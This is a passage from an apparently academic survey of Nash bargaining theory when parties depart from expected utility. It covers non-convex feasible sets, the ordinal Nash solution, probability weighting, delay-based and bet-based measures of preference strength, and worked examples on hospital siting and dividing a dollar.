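Some feasible sets are convex without lotteries, and departures from expected utility do not affect that. When two parties divide $100, for example, the average of any two possible divisions is also possible, because the amounts still add up to $100. If each party values its average amount at least as highly as the average of its values for the two original amounts, the new division is at least as good for both parties as the midpoint of the straight line between the original pairs of values.

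If two parties are dividing $100 and each has utility √m for m dollars, giving everything to one party produces utilities of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The point halfway between them is (5, 5). An even split gives each party $50, which is worth 7.07, so the parties can reach (5, 5) by throwing some of the money away. Theorists call a feasible set comprehensive if the parties can always discard value like this, down to the disagreement point. The same reasoning works for weighted averages, so it covers every point on the line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). It doesn't use probabilities, so it also holds when the odds are unknown.

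The argument holds only if the average of two agreements is itself an agreement and the parties do not prefer extremes. A firm that needs $100 to avoid bankruptcy may have almost no use for $50, so an even split could be worth much less to it than half the value of $100.

Allowing lotteries as well causes no problems if the parties are risk-averse in money and never overweight a probability, so that w(p) ≤ p for every p. Each party then values a lottery at no more than its expected utility, which is no more than the utility of receiving its average payment for certain. The parties can therefore do at least as well by agreeing on the average payments instead.

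The towns have no such option, because no policy lies halfway between A and B, and half a hospital in each town would be useless. The clinics are the nearest substitute, but they are a separate policy with their own costs, and either town might value them below 0.5. Even if both towns valued them at 0.5 or more, C would supply only one point on the line, and the towns would still have no policy worth, say, (0.75, 0.25). Unlike a choice among three large policies, a long list of small projects could come close to a divisible budget, because the towns could trade the projects one by one.

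Divisible goods do not always solve the problem either. Suppose two firms that cannot pay each other share a market in which customers buy 10 − P units at price P. Firm 1 has no production costs, while firm 2 pays 4 per unit. Alone, firm 1 would charge 5 and earn 25, and firm 2 would charge 7 and earn 9. If they split the customers evenly at a price of 6, they earn 12 and 4. That is less than the 12.5 and 4.5 they would earn on average by tossing a coin for the whole market. No other price or split reaches both figures, because the firms must share one price and each does best at a different one. According to *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020), the economist Robert Bishop noticed in 1960 that unequal costs can have this effect, and warned that Nash's solution does not apply if the firms cannot make side payments.

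### How much damage does an inward bend do?

Without convexity, agreements can again tie for the highest product. Take the agreements (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) again, where a fair draw beats both under expected utility. With w(p) = p², the draw is worth 0.425 to each party. Its product is 0.18, compared with 0.24 for either agreement, so both one-sided agreements are now solutions. With the 1992 curve, the draw is worth 0.51 to each party, and its product of 0.26 is still higher than that of either agreement.

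Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, worked out how far the frontier can bend inwards before the formula stops picking a unique agreement. Maximising a product of gains, with or without exponents for bargaining power, is the same as maximising a weighted sum of their logarithms, so the condition concerns a plot of the logarithms rather than the gains. If the set is closed, bounded above and comprehensive, and contains something better than disagreement for both parties, the maximiser is unique for every division of bargaining power exactly when the frontier of this plot is strictly curved outwards. They call such problems log-convex. Every convex problem that meets the conditions on the set is log-convex, and so are some non-convex ones.

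If the towns have only A, B and draws between them, and w(p) = p², the feasible set bends sharply inwards but the problem is still log-convex. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the logarithmic plot is an enlargement of the one for expected utility. If town 1 has bargaining power α and town 2 has 1 − α, the solution selects A with probability α, as it does under expected utility.

Adding C removes this protection. With equal bargaining power the towns choose C, and they keep choosing it until town 1's exponent is about 5.02 times town 2's. At that ratio, C ties with a lottery that selects A with probability 0.61 and C otherwise. If town 1 has any more power, the solution jumps to a lottery of this kind, and town 2's value drops from 0.45 to about 0.07. An arbitrator who slightly misjudges the towns' bargaining power could therefore recommend a very different agreement.

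### Accepting several solutions

Theorists who extend Nash's solution to non-convex sets usually have to weaken one of his axioms or allow more than one answer. Their proposals are easiest to compare on one small set. Let the possible agreements give the parties utilities of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), with disagreement at (0, 0). The parties can discard utility but cannot use lotteries. In each of the three agreements, the parties' utilities multiply to 36.

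Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal utilities in a symmetrical problem, which can force a bad agreement when the set is not convex. Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) gives the example of a set containing only (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The only point with equal utilities is (0, 0), which is worse for both parties than either alternative. Xu and Yoshihara therefore separate two ideas that Nash's axiom combined. Anonymity requires a solution that includes one agreement in a symmetrical problem to include its mirror image as well. Equity requires every solution to give the parties equal utilities. On non-convex sets, a theorist can require anonymity without equity.

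In 1980, Mamoru Kaneko let the solution contain every agreement with the largest product. He also assumed continuity, which means roughly that a small change in the problem cannot suddenly make a chosen agreement unacceptable. Xu and Yoshihara proved in 2006 that efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and a set-valued version of independence of irrelevant alternatives are enough to characterise this solution without continuity.

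Their proof begins with two agreements that have the same product, such as (3, 12) and (9, 4). Multiplying party 2's utilities by three quarters gives (3, 9) and (9, 3), which are mirror images. By efficiency and anonymity, the solution to this pair must contain both agreements, and by scale invariance so must the solution to the original pair. An agreement with a smaller product, such as (6, 5), can be improved until it ties with (3, 12), in this case by raising party 1's utility to 7.2, which brings the product up to 36. When the improved agreement is removed, independence of irrelevant alternatives leaves (3, 12) as the only solution. An agreement is therefore never in the solution if another feasible agreement has a larger product. Nash's own proof needed a line with the whole feasible set on one side of it, but this one compares agreements two at a time, so the shape of the set does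 not matter.

Marco Mariotti extended the theory in 1998 and 1999 to finite lists of agreements, the form a choice between policies often takes. In 1999 he replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a fairness condition named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. It rejects an agreement if, after the parties' utilities in it are swapped, another agreement is better for both. Combined with scale invariance, this condition again gives Nash's product. If the agreements are (1, 8) and (5, 4), halving party 2's utilities gives (1, 4) and (5, 2). Swapping the first produces (4, 1), and (5, 2) is better for both, so (1, 8) is rejected. Whenever two agreements have different products, some rescaling rules out the one with the smaller product in this way.

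In the example, Kaneko's solution contains all three agreements and Mariotti's condition eliminates none of them, so the arbitrator still has to choose. One refinement by Xu and Yoshihara, the equitable Nash solution, compares each party's gain with its greatest possible gain, which is 9 for party 1 and 12 for party 2. The worse-off party gets a third of its maximum under (3, 12) and (9, 4) but half under (6, 6), so this solution selects (6, 6). However, it can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing an agreement may change a party's greatest possible gain. Nakamura's *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* weakens that axiom by applying it only when both parties' greatest possible gains stay the same.

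### Insisting on a single answer

Lin Zhou took the opposite approach in 1997. He required a single answer and kept independence of irrelevant alternatives, but dropped symmetry and imposed scale invariance only on convex problems. Any solution that also gives both parties a gain over disagreement must then select one of the agreements with the largest weighted product of gains. If party 1 has even slightly more bargaining power, the solution is (9, 4), but if the parties have equal power, the theorem does not determine which of the three agreements they get.

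Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, filled this gap under full scale invariance. Their solutions break ties by maximising a second product with different exponents, and then further products if there are more parties. When two parties have equal power in the first round, all the tied agreements have the same product, so the second round must select whichever is best for party 1 or whichever is best for party 2, and can never select (6, 6). Insisting on one answer while keeping those axioms therefore amounts to letting one party break the ties.

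Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, wanted a single answer that treats the parties symmetrically and does not jump when the problem changes slightly. They published their solution in its final form in 1996. They first fill in all the straight lines between feasible points, as if lotteries were available and the parties maximised expected utility. They then find the Nash solution of this larger set and move from it in a straight line towards the disagreement point until they reach something the parties can agree to.

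In the example, the larger set includes the line from (3, 12) to (9, 4), and its Nash solution is (6, 8). The first feasible point on the straight line from there back to (0, 0) is (4.5, 6). No feasible agreement is better for both parties, but party 1 could have 6 instead of 4.5 without making party 2 worse off, so the solution is only weakly efficient. The loss can be much larger. Xu and Yoshihara give the set (1, 36), (36, 1) and (2, 18), where the same construction selects (2, 2), although (2, 18) is available and gives party 1 the same amount.

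| Solution | What it gives up | Choice from (3, 12), (6, 6), (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko; Xu and Yoshihara | A single answer | All three |
| Equitable Nash solution | Full independence of irrelevant alternatives | (6, 6) |
| Zhou, with equal power | Symmetry | One of the three |
| Iterated products, with equal power in the first round | Symmetry | (3, 12) or (9, 4) |
| Conley and Wilkie | Full efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives | (4.5, 6) |
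| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Full efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives | (4.5, 6) |

Conley and Wilkie replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called ethical monotonicity, which uses the solution of the filled-in set as a benchmark. If some agreements are removed but the filled-in version of the remaining set still contains the benchmark, the condition requires that neither party gain from the removal.

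They wanted lotteries to count as opportunities without being acceptable as settlements. In their example, two free people toss a coin to decide who becomes the other's slave. Both might prefer the toss to staying free, and it gives them equal prospects, but the result is not an equal society. The loser would also back out unless a contract prevented it.

This reasoning depends on the parties maximising expected utility. If they do, the benchmark is what a lottery would be worth to them. If the towns instead have w(p) = p², the filled-in set still has its Nash solution at (0.5, 0.5), but the fair draw is worth only (0.25, 0.25) and no other lottery is better than C for both towns. The towns could not have reached the benchmark, so they did not give it up. The construction still selects C, but Conley and Wilkie's justification for it no longer applies.

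The product rule does not depend on that justification. It requires scale invariance, but the usual defence of that axiom still holds, since rank-dependent utilities have no natural zero or unit either. Xu and Yoshihara add that one can defend the axiom on ethical grounds, because it prevents the strength of a party's feelings from affecting the outcome. Peitler rejects the extensions of both Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because they can abandon their original choice once a draw becomes available.

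### Coarse Nash solutions

All these proposals, including those that need a tie-break, rank agreements by a formula. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, question whether an arbitrator can always do so. They split the set-valued version of independence of irrelevant alternatives into two parts. Suppose new agreements become available and the new solution still includes some of the old ones. The first part requires that any old agreement in the new solution was also in the original solution. The second requires that every agreement in the original solution remains in the new one.

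Critics of Nash have mostly attacked the former, but Nakada and Nakamura object to the latter. Suppose an arbitrator accepts both an equal agreement E and an unequal agreement U with a higher total, because neither is clearly better. Then a third agreement, E′, becomes available, which is better than E for both parties but has a lower total than U. It seems reasonable to accept U and E′ and drop E. The axiom forbids this because it requires the arbitrator to keep E if U is kept.

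They replace that part with two weaker conditions. An agreement that is in the solutions of two separate problems must also be in the solution of the combined problem. And if a problem is expanded but the solution includes none of the added agreements, it must still include every agreement it included before. With efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, these conditions lead to what they call coarse Nash solutions. The arbitrator uses the change in the logarithm of each party's utility to specify which changes count as clear improvements, and accepts every agreement that no available change would clearly improve. A change that benefits both parties must count as an improvement, one that benefits neither must not, and two successive improvements must together count as an improvement.

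For example, the arbitrator could treat a change as a clear improvement if both parties gain or if the product rises by more than 20 per cent. Suppose the possible agreements include E = (6, 6) and U = (3, 12), which both have a product of 36. If E′ = (6.5, 6.5) becomes available, E is eliminated because both parties prefer E′. U remains because the product at E′ is 42.25, only 17 per cent higher than at U. Nash's own solution would keep only E′.

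A different version suits an arbitrator who is unsure of the parties' bargaining power. A change counts as an improvement only if it raises the weighted product under every set of exponents the arbitrator considers plausible. With a single set of exponents, this is the weighted Nash solution, while at the other extreme, coarse solutions accept every weakly efficient agreement. Nakada and Nakamura prove that a coarse solution always contains a weighted Nash solution, and that it contains the Nash solution itself if it treats the parties alike.

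The margin is useful when the arbitrator has only rough estimates of how the parties weight probabilities. For the towns with the 1992 curve, the fair draw and a lottery that selects A with probability 0.1 and C otherwise both have a product of 0.177, about 13 per cent below C's. With the 20 per cent margin, the fair draw is removed from the shortlist because both towns prefer C to it. The other lottery is worth 0.55 to town 1 and 0.32 to town 2, and it stays on the shortlist because town 1 prefers it to C. The arbitrator then needs another reason to choose between that lottery and C.

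## Can Nash's solution be defined without expected utility?

So far, the arbitrator has multiplied the two parties' values, as Nash did. Once parties weight probabilities, it is no longer clear which numbers to multiply, or why. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, avoid this question by defining the solution without utilities. They describe agreements in physical terms, such as a tariff or a division of money, and assume only that each party can rank lotteries over those agreements and disagreement. They call the result the ordinal Nash solution because it depends only on these rankings.

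### Threats and answers

Let px be the lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. An agreement y is an ordinal Nash solution if two conditions hold for every available x and every p:

- if party 1 prefers px to y, then party 2 finds py at least as good as x;
- if party 2 prefers px to y, then party 1 finds py at least as good as x.

Suppose the proposed agreement is y and party 1 demands x instead, which creates a risk of 1 − p that the talks will collapse. Party 1's threat is credible if it would rather run that risk for x than settle for y. Party 2 can answer the threat if it would rather run the same risk to keep y than accept x. The solution is an agreement for which each party can answer every credible threat the other makes. The lotteries appear only in these threats, and the parties can settle without holding one.

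In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, the Union's utility was 1 − t and the candidate's was √t, and Nash's formula gave a tariff of 1/3. A tariff of 0.2 would raise the Union's utility from 0.67 to 0.8, so the Union would accept a breakdown risk of up to 16.7 per cent to demand it. The candidate would accept a risk of up to 22.5 per cent to keep the tariff at 1/3, so it can hold out. The candidate cannot defend the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff of 0.38 in the same way. The Union would accept a risk of up to 7.3 per cent to bring it down to 1/3, but the candidate would accept no more than 6.6 per cent to keep it at 0.38, so it would give in at a risk of 7 per cent.

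### Why expected utility leads back to the product

If both parties maximise expected utility, the ordinal Nash solution is Nash's own. Set each party's utility for disagreement at 0, and let y give both of them a gain. Suppose that party 1 prefers x to y and party 2 prefers y to x. Party 1 can make a credible threat whenever p·u₁(x) > u₁(y), which means that p is above u₁(y)/u₁(x). Party 2 has an answer whenever p·u₂(y) ≥ u₂(x), which means that p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y). Party 2 can therefore answer every credible threat exactly when

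u₁(y)/u₁(x) ≥ u₂(x)/u₂(y), or equivalently u₁(y)·u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x)·u₂(x).

The same inequality results if party 2 is the one that prefers x. If both parties prefer x to y, x defeats y even without risk and also has a larger product. An agreement that gives one party no gain cannot be a solution, because that party would run almost any risk to get something better. So y passes the test if and only if no available agreement has a larger product.

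The proof also gives the product a meaning. One agreement has a larger product than another if the party that prefers it would accept a greater risk of breakdown to get it than the other party would accept to prevent it. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had already described negotiators who weigh this risk, and John Harsanyi argued in 1956 that Zeuthen's theory was equivalent to Nash's.

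### The revised axioms

Nash needed an axiom to ensure that the choice of scale for each party's utility did not affect the solution. The ordinal definition uses no utility numbers, so Rubinstein and colleagues need only efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, each restated in terms of preferences.

Efficiency keeps its usual meaning. Symmetry applies when relabelling the agreements would exchange the parties' preferences, and it requires the solution to be an agreement whose label does not change. If two identical people divide a dollar, exchanging their shares changes every division except the even one, so the solution must be the even division.

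Independence of irrelevant alternatives changes more. Nash's axiom compares two sets of agreements, but the new one keeps the set fixed and compares two sets of preferences. Suppose y is the solution, and party 1 then becomes more nervous about risking y for something better. If its attitude to agreements worse than y stays the same, the axiom requires y to remain the solution. Party 1 can now make fewer credible threats, but it can answer party 2's threats as well as before. Anyone who doubts Nash's original axiom can doubt this one too, because party 1 becomes more cautious without getting a worse agreement.

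The proof that these axioms lead to Nash's solution under expected utility resembles Nash's own. We can rescale the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the agreement y with the largest product is (1, 1). No agreement then has utilities that sum to more than 2. Two other parties could rank the agreements in the same way but have utilities that sum to exactly 2 for every efficient agreement. Their problem would be symmetrical, so efficiency and symmetry would make y its solution.

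The last step is to replace the imagined parties with the real ones, one at a time. An efficient agreement worth q < 1 to party 1 is worth 2 − q to the imagined party 2, who would accept a breakdown risk of up to 1 − 1/(2 − q) to get it instead of y. The real party 2 values the agreement at 2 − q or less, so it accepts no more risk. Neither replacement makes a party bolder about demanding more than y, or changes its attitude to agreements worse than y. y therefore remains the solution under the revised axiom.

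This argument still needs a form of convexity. For every lottery over two agreements, there must be a single agreement that both parties find exactly as good as the lottery. Divisions of money usually meet this condition, but the three hospital policies do not.

### Which preferences does the theory cover?

Rubinstein and colleagues wanted their definition to work for parties who violate expected utility, but they imposed several conditions on preferences, which Bastianello and LiCalzi list. One of these, homogeneity, rules out many preferences. Suppose a party finds agreement x exactly as good as a chance q of its best agreement, with disagreement otherwise. Homogeneity requires it to find a chance p of x exactly as good as a chance pq of its best agreement.

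The common ratio effect violates homogeneity. Under rank-dependent utility, a party values px at w(p)·u(x) if disagreement is its worst outcome and has a utility of 0. Homogeneity then requires w(pq) = w(p)·w(q) for all p and q. The only continuous weighting functions that satisfy this are powers, such as p². Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank proved that power functions cannot produce the common ratio effect.

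In *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory* (1995), Grant and Kajii objected that the 1992 conditions exclude essentially all the rank-dependent and betweenness preferences that can explain the paradoxes. Betweenness preferences include Gul's disappointment aversion. Their version requires only what they call a disagreement linear representation. Each party must have some scale v on which px is worth p·v(x), so that value is linear in probability when the only other possible outcome is disagreement. Its choices between other lotteries may violate expected utility.

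Some rank-dependent parties have such a scale. If w(p) = p², taking the square root of the party's values turns p²·u(x) into p·√u(x). The earlier proof then works with √u(x) in place of u(x), so the ordinal Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' values on the new scales. Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, illustrate this with two parties who follow Yaari's dual theory and divide one unit of money. If their weighting functions are p^k₁ and p^k₂, party 1 gets k₂/(k₁ + k₂). With powers of 4 and 2, for example, party 1 gets a third.

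Grant and Kajii's version still rules out the common ratio effect when the losing outcome is disagreement, because any party with such a scale satisfies homogeneity. It does allow the Allais answers, which are consistent with power functions.

Bastianello and LiCalzi found that an ordinal Nash solution can be derived mainly from homogeneity. For each party, they score an agreement by the chance of getting that party's best agreement that the party finds as good as the agreement being scored. If both parties satisfy homogeneity and always prefer a higher chance of an agreement to a lower one, any agreement with the largest product of scores is an ordinal Nash solution. This holds even when the set of agreements is not convex, although there may then be more than one solution.

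### A formula for parties who weight probabilities

Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, apply the 1992 definition directly, without assuming homogeneity. Two parties divide a dollar, and each values a chance p of a share at w(p) times the utility of that share. This covers rank-dependent utility, and also Gul's theory, in which w(p) = p/[1 + β(1 − p)].

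If both parties have the same weighting function, it does not affect the solution. Party 1 has a credible threat when w(p) is above u₁(y)/u₁(x), and party 2 can answer it when w(p) is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y). Because w is the same increasing function in both conditions, comparing these ratios is enough, as it was under expected utility. The solution therefore maximises the product of the parties' utilities for their shares.

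When the parties' weighting functions differ, small demands determine the answer. Suppose party 1 demands a small extra amount ε. It would accept only a small breakdown risk r in return, so its weight on getting the share is about 1 − w₁′(1)·r, where w₁′(1) is the slope of its weighting function at certainty. A slope of 2 means that a breakdown risk of 1 per cent lowers the value of the agreement by about 2 per cent.

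If u₁′ is the extra utility party 1 would get per unit of money, the greatest risk it would accept is about

r₁ = ε·u₁′ / [w₁′(1)·u₁].

Party 2, which would lose ε, would accept a risk of up to about

r₂ = ε·u₂′ / [w₂′(1)·u₂]

to keep its share. It can answer party 1's demand if r₂ is at least r₁. If party 2 is the one demanding ε, party 1 can answer if r₁ is at least r₂. At the solution the two risks must therefore be equal, which means that

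w₂′(1)·u₁′/u₁ = w₁′(1)·u₂′/u₂.

This is the condition for maximising

u₁^a × u₂^b, with a = w₂′(1) and b = w₁′(1).

The exponent on each party's utility is the slope of the *other* party's weighting function. The expression has the same form as Nash's solution with unequal bargaining power, but an arbitrator who uses it does not have to judge how powerful the parties are, because the exponents come from their attitudes to risk. Only attitudes close to certainty matter, so two parties who weight every chance below 1 differently can still have equal exponents.

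The derivation covers only small demands, so it gives a necessary condition for a solution but does not prove that one exists. The published version, *The Nash bargaining solution for decision weight utility functions* (1998), adds conditions for existence and uniqueness.

### Dividing a dollar

Suppose each party's utility equals its share of the dollar. Party 1 is disappointment-averse with β = 1, and party 2 maximises expected utility, so its β is 0. Under Gul's theory the slope at certainty is 1 + β, which is 2 for party 1 and 1 for party 2. If x is party 1's share, the formula maximises x·(1 − x)², so party 1 gets 1/3 of the dollar.

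An even split fails because party 2 can safely demand 60 cents. It would accept a breakdown risk of up to 16.7 per cent for the extra 10 cents, while party 1 would accept at most 11.1 per cent to keep its 50. When party 1 has a third of the dollar, party 2 can no longer safely demand more. Party 2 would accept a risk of up to 11.1 per cent to raise its share from 67 to 75 cents, but party 1 would accept up to 14.3 per cent to keep its third.

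Large demands do not upset the solution either. If party 1 demands a share x above 1/3, its threat is credible when p is above 2/(3x + 1), and party 2 has an answer when p is at least 3(1 − x)/2. Party 2 can therefore answer every credible threat if

2/(3x + 1) ≥ 3(1 − x)/2,

which simplifies to (3x − 1)² ≥ 0 and is always true. Demands by party 2 lead to the same inequality.

Rubinstein and colleagues also restated the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution without utilities. It is the agreement that each party finds exactly as good as the same chance p of its best agreement, with disagreement otherwise. For party 1, a chance p of the whole dollar is worth p/(2 − p), and for party 2 it is worth p. If party 1 gets y and party 2 gets 1 − y, then p = 1 − y and

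y = (1 − y)/(1 + y), or y² + 2y − 1 = 0.

The solution is y = √2 − 1, so party 1 gets about 41 cents and party 2 about 59. Each party finds its share as good as a 59 per cent chance of the whole dollar. Party 1 loses less from its disappointment aversion than under the ordinal Nash solution, which depends on how party 1 reacts to very small risks.

The example also shows why Bastianello and LiCalzi need homogeneity, which Gul's party violates. A share x is as good for party 1 as a chance 2x/(1 + x) of the whole dollar, and the remaining share is as good for party 2 as a chance 1 − x of the whole dollar. The product of these two chances is largest when party 1 gets 41 cents, but the ordinal Nash solution gives it 33 cents.

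### When no agreement passes the test

Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and to be unique. They identified a large family of preferences for which a solution always exists. According to Dagan and colleagues, any party with preferences outside this family can be paired with a party whose preferences are inside it so that no solution exists.

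The curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 shows how this can happen. Its slope at certainty is infinite, so the formula's exponents are undefined. If both parties have the same curve, this doesn't matter, because the curve cancels out. But suppose they are dividing a dollar, and γ is 0.61 for party 1, as estimated in 1992, and 0.69 for party 2. Starting from an even split, party 2 would accept a breakdown risk of about 0.21 per cent to gain one more cent, while party 1 would accept only about 0.08 per cent to keep that cent.

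Giving party 2 a larger share does not solve the problem. As the demand shrinks, the risk party 1 would accept falls towards zero much faster than the risk party 2 would accept. So as long as party 1 has any of the dollar, party 2 can make a small demand that party 1 cannot counter. If party 1 has nothing, it would take almost any risk to get something, and party 2 would give in. No division therefore passes the test, even though the two parties' curves are very similar.

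An arbitrator could replace these curves with others that have finite slopes, but the choice of slope would determine the result. Experiments with chances of 80 or 90 per cent do not measure the slope at 100 per cent. They do suggest the slope matters, since the Zurich students' preferences shifted most sharply when one option was certain.

### Objections to the ordinal solution

Mariotti (1993) commented on the new definition in *On "On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution"*, and Grant and Kajii criticised the definition two years later.

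One difficulty arises when agreements can themselves be lotteries. Suppose the towns choosing a hospital policy may also agree to a draw, both have the 1992 curve with γ = 0.61, and they combine the odds of the draw with the risk of breakdown. The clinics, policy C, are worth 0.45 to each town, more than the fair draw. Town 1 now demands a draw that selects policy A with probability 0.7 and policy B otherwise, at a breakdown risk of 15 per cent. The demand gives town 1 a 59.5 per cent chance of the hospital, which it values at 0.47, more than the clinics, so its threat is credible. If town 2 holds out for the clinics, it has an 85 per cent chance of getting one, worth 0.29. If it accepts the draw, it has a 30 per cent chance of the hospital, worth 0.32. Town 2 therefore gives in, and C fails the test.

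No other even-handed agreement passes the test either. Both towns prefer C to every lottery that gives A and B equal chances, so C defeats all of them. If any agreement passes, it must favour one town, and since the towns have the same preferences, its mirror image must pass too. The ordinal Nash solution therefore cannot give the towns a single fair answer here, although maximising the product of their values still selects C.

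An arbitrator can avoid this by allowing only definite outcomes. C then passes, because A gives town 2 nothing and B gives town 1 nothing, so each town can hold out against any demand. But this restriction also excludes the fair draw when both towns maximise expected utility and would prefer it to the clinics. The restriction is easier to accept for divisible goods, where averaging the shares can replace a lottery.

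Another objection is that breakdown risk should not determine who gets what. In the dollar example, party 1 loses 17 cents because of how it feels about a breakdown that never happens. A party may also be unable to create a breakdown risk of exactly 10 per cent and convince the other side that it will go through with it.

Houba and colleagues offer a partial reply. A party that wants slightly more will accept only a slight risk, so the solution does not depend on large and implausible threats. Burgos, Grant and Kajii, in *Bargaining and boldness*, add some support from a model in which the parties take turns making offers. They define a party's marginal boldness as its willingness to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement. As the risk of breakdown becomes very small, the parties reach an agreement at which they are equally bold. With smooth preferences, every ordinal Nash solution has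 this property, which is the equality of r₁ and r₂ in the derivation above. However, *Corrigendum to "bargaining and boldness"* shows that this support does not extend to more than two parties when the parties behave as in the Allais paradox.

Bastianello and LiCalzi doubt that only attitudes to risk should matter. If two risk-neutral people bargain over a prize worth €1 to one and €1,000 to the other, Nash's solution divides it as if it were worth €1 to both. The ordinal version explains this result but does not quite justify it. The second person has a thousand times as much to gain from a better deal, but also a thousand times as much to lose if the talks fail, so the greatest risk that person would accept is unchanged.

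### Measuring strength of preference by delay

Dagan and colleagues replace the risk of breakdown with delay. An agreement y is a time-preference Nash solution if, whenever one party would rather wait t for x than have y now, the other would rather wait t for y than have x now. They assume that the parties discount the future at the same rate and that a given delay reduces the gain from any agreement, including a lottery, by the same proportion.

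The earlier proof also works when the discount for a delay replaces the probability p. Under these assumptions, the solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement. Each party's weighting function affects how much it values a lottery, but not how long it would wait for one. The definition therefore needs no special assumptions about attitudes to risk, even when the available agreements include lotteries.

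For the dollar, this solution is an even split, because party 1's disappointment aversion affects only lotteries and no lottery gives the two parties values that sum to more than 1. In the hospital example, the solution gives the same results as multiplying the towns' values. An arbitrator can use it to justify multiplying values that already include probability weighting.

Dagan and colleagues characterise the solution with six axioms. Four resemble standard ones: efficiency, symmetry, invariance to the scale of utility, and a requirement to ignore agreements that are worse than disagreement for either party. The other two concern time. If one party becomes more impatient and the other more patient, the solution must not move in favour of the first. The sixth axiom requires the parties to choose the usual solution today even if they know that it will take effect from a certain date should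 they fail to agree by then.

The proof also needs convexity, which here means that for every plan to have one agreement until some date and another afterwards, some single immediate agreement is exactly as good for both parties. Dagan and colleagues admit that this assumption is not innocuous. Without it, a solution still exists but may not be unique, as in some of the non-convex examples.

Using delay means that a party's impatience can also reduce its share. If party 1 discounted the future at twice party 2's rate, it would wait only half as long for the same proportional gain, and the exponent in its utility function would be half of party 2's. It would then get a third of the dollar, the same share it got under the ordinal Nash solution because of its disappointment aversion. Oscar Volij and Eyal Winter have proposed another version, which uses shares of a lottery's payoffs instead of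 delay or risk.

### Measuring it by bets

Webb (2010), in *Agreeing to Spin the Subjective Roulette Wheel*, considers parties who must agree on a definite outcome, such as a division of £100. A 1969 theorem of Lloyd Shapley's implies, roughly, that no sensible solution can depend only on how each party ranks the outcomes, so the arbitrator also needs a measure of how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. Webb gets this measure from bets on an event that the parties have agreed to use, such as a coin landing heads, in what he calls a conditional bargaining problem.

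Suppose a party values a bet that pays x if the coin lands heads and y otherwise at

ρ·u(x) + (1 − ρ)·u(y),

where x is the better prize and ρ is the weight it gives to heads. The weight need not be one half. To find the outcome z that is halfway between x and y in utility, Webb uses a method that Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues published in 2003. The arbitrator first finds the sure outcome that the party considers as good as a bet between x and z, and then does the same for a bet between z and y. The party then compares a bet whose prizes are these two sure outcomes with the original bet between x and y. If it finds them equally good, then

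ρ²·u(x) + 2ρ(1 − ρ)·u(z) + (1 − ρ)²·u(y) = ρ·u(x) + (1 − ρ)·u(y).

Collecting terms and dividing by ρ(1 − ρ) gives

u(z) = ½·u(x) + ½·u(y).

The weight ρ has disappeared, so a party's distrust of coin tosses doesn't affect the measured midpoint. The arbitrator can repeat the procedure to find an outcome any fraction of the way from disagreement to the party's best outcome. Webb calls these outcomes subjective mixtures, and the parties never have to settle on a bet.

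He then requires a solution to move both parties the same fraction of the way from disagreement to their best outcomes. No available agreement may give them a higher common fraction, and neither may end up worse off than under disagreement. These conditions select the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, calculated from utilities for definite outcomes. The disappointment-averse party 1 would therefore get half the money, rather than the 41 per cent it gets when Rubinstein and colleagues measure its prospects by chances of the whole amount. The curvature of utility still affects the division, so party 1 would get about £38 if its utility were the square root of its share.

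Webb also restates the ordinal Nash solution with subjective mixtures in place of breakdown risks. Suppose one party considers its current share less than half as good as the one it demands. The other must then consider the share it would have to accept no more than half as good as its current one. The same must hold for every other fraction. This leads to Nash's product for a broad class of preferences, but Webb prefers his own conditions because they always give a solution. With three or more parties, his solution may leave one of them with less than it could have had without making the others worse off. He accepts this because the parties might consider it unfair for only one of them to gain.

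Webb's method is less secure if a party's measured utilities change with the event it bets on. The parties would then have to choose between events such as the coin toss and tomorrow's weather, knowing that the choice could affect their shares. Under most popular theories of choice, measured utilities do not change in this way, but Webb does not say how the parties should choose an event if the utilities do change.

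| Solution | How it measures strength of preference | Party 1's share of the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal Nash | Breakdown risk | 0.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, restated by Rubinstein and colleagues | Chance of the best agreement | 0.41 |
| Time-preference Nash, equal discount rates | Delay | 0.50 |
| Webb | Subjective mixtures | 0.50 |

All four would split the dollar evenly if party 1 maximised expected utility. The ordinal Nash solution is easiest to defend when the parties can walk out, because party 1's fear of a collapse then weakens its position whether or not an arbitrator approves. If the arbitrator can keep the talks going until the parties agree, breakdown is not a real threat, and there is less reason to let the fear of it cost party 1 a sixth of the dollar.

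## Who gains when one party becomes more averse to risk?

Under expected utility, a party that becomes more cautious usually gets a worse deal. If parties weight probabilities, the effect depends on where the caution comes from and on what happens when a party turns down an offer.

### The result under expected utility

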